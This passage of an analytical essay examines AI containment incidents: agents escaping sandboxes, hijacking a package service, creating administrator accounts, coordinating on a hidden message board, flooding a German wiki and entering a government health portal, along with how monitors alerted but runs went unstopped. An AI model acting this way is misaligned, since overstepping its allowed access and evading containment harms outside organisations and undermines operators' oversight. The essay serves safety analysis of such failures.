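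The monitoring worked well. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring detected the incident about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and that a person began investigating three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for more than two hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI met its August target of raising an alert within 30 minutes, but pausing the activity took over an hour longer than the further 30 minutes allowed.

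When OpenAI looked back, it found other agents that had reached outside services in the same way. Its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases, sometimes because the agent hadn't got the information it was looking for and the review process treated that as a sign that it hadn't got out of its environment either.

The company stopped running its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned training of the model involved. It also added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent a repeat. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of the changes, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The cutoff addresses the step that failed in September, but somebody still has to decide to order it.

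### Where the cases differ

The table sorts the main cases by the points on which the competing views of containment disagree.

| Case | What failed | Reason for crossing | Changes to surroundings | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | A sandbox | Instructions to escape | None reported beyond public posts about its exploit | The model emailed a researcher |
| OpenAI's long-running model | A sandbox with an undiscovered weakness | Posting a result | None reported beyond the public post | Staff removed the post after others had seen it |
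| Hugging Face, July | A package service with unknown flaws, and isolation between agents that never existed | Passing a test | Extensive | Several alerts before the attack, but no lasting stop |
| Anthropic's and Google's tests | Environments open to the internet by mistake | Attacking targets the models often took to be simulated | One malicious package published | Mostly found afterwards |
| OpenAI, September | A gap in network restrictions | Answering a question | None reported | Alert in 15 minutes, stop after more than two hours |

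None of the uninstructed agents seems to have sought freedom or power for its own sake. This fits the modest explanation, in which a boundary is an obstacle to a task, much better than Bostrom's convergent goals. The Hugging Face agents sought credentials, computing access and general-purpose tools, and many of them said these might be useful to the group, but they did so to pass a test.

Only the Hugging Face case strongly supports the critics' more radical claim that a system can change its environment until the operator's original analysis no longer applies. During the cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package service that agents had used for messages. Some changes outlasted the agents that made them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test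 in which another internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. That model started in the altered environment $E'$, where earlier agents had already done the hardest part of the work.

OpenAI staff noticed problems well before the attack. An internal team discovered the message board and unauthorised internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July agents' heavy use of the package service caused an outage, and investigators then found that agents had taken over the service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the people in charge of the response hadn't grasped the importance of the message board. Agents were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI's next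 alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

In the earlier arithmetic on layers and monitors, each catch ended the attempt. If only one alert in five leads to a stop, monitors that catch 10% of failed tries protect no better than monitors that catch 2% and always stop the agent. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if staff had then stopped the run.

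### Poor engineering or a failing guarantee

Much of this looks like poor engineering. OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential for the package service, connected that service to the internet, and resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over the service. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the attack, including monitoring that OpenAI already used for its products. In a separate episode, OpenAI agents wrote thousands of posts on an old German wiki. The software developer Simon Willison blames a "quite naïve" assumption that an agent limited to reading web pages couldn't change them. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that Xbow, which sells AI agents that look for security holes, once forgot to switch on an agent's guardrails in a lab test, and the agent broke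 into a system and stole credentials.

Most of the remedies are also conventional. OpenAI plans to reduce permissions, separate networks, strengthen isolation and speed up shutdown, all of which security engineers recommended long before AI agents existed. Instructions also help. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its usual level when OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its coding product.

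*Glimpses of superintelligence* argues that the sandbox's design wasn't grossly negligent, since the agents had no direct internet access and leading companies employ very good engineers. The engineers' skill is weak evidence, because good engineers evidently made several of these mistakes. The flaws are better evidence. In July, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown weakness in the package service, two days after OpenAI had rebuilt the service and closed the earlier routes. This is close to Arbital's prediction that when one strategy is blocked, a capable search will find the nearest unblocked one.

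OpenAI's long-running model offers the clearest comparison. Earlier models had given up when they met similar constraints, but this one found a way through in an hour. OpenAI presumably hadn't weakened the sandbox in the meantime, so $E$ stayed much the same while $c$ rose.

The agents' greater capability may have come from their training and reasoning budgets rather than from greater raw intelligence. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets, some far larger than OpenAI's products allow. A developer could therefore lose an environmental guarantee by training for persistence or raising a reasoning budget, even if its model's scores on ordinary tests hardly changed.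 OpenAI now describes its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across several systems when safeguards are insufficient.

The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. A weakness that earlier models couldn't find was always an engineering fault, but it did no damage until a model could exploit it. Operators thought their environments made escape impossible, when the earlier models just weren't capable of it. Transformer, an AI policy publication, calls the ease of the July breach worrying for what it implies about both the models' abilities and OpenAI's internal controls, and that seems right.

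The incidents are therefore good evidence that some guarantees that depend on a system's inability to break them have begun to fail. None of the uninstructed escapes tested well-built containment, so they are poor evidence that it fails too. In July the agents could use a shared service with internet access, and repeated warnings went unheeded. In September there was an unguarded route out. A fairer test began in October, when OpenAI resumed training with two independent blocks and no live internet access.

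### Which failures become public

The known cases aren't a representative sample, because an escape is more likely to come to light if it harms another company, leaves public traces or happens at a developer that publishes its mistakes. The German wiki episode became known because outside researchers found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they counted roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised rules for future reporting. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Google reportedly made no announcement about Gemini at first because it judged that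 the three organisations had suffered no damage.

Developers also miss incidents in their own records. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal while looking for figures on drug spending. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later and told the Australian government 30 days after that. Anthropic's first review of its tests covered 141,006 sessions but missed a fourth incident, from January, because the review left out the sessions where it happened.

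Three incidents in 141,006 sessions is about one in 47,000, but most sessions presumably gave the model no chance to attack anything real, so this figure doesn't measure how often a model does so when it can. The underlying behaviour, trying to take actions that are out of scope or explicitly forbidden, is much more common, though most attempts never reach anyone outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in this way in 12.6% of runs on hacking tests and Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

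Other biases make the danger look greater than it is in ordinary use. Many of the best-documented cases come from hacking tests in which developers had switched off safeguards, told the models to attack something and, in OpenAI's case, included tasks that couldn't be done. OpenAI has also published far more detail than Google, so its containment may look worse by comparison than it is. Sandboxes that hold attract no attention, and developers don't publish how many agents looked for a way out and failed, so outsiders can't calculate how often containment works.
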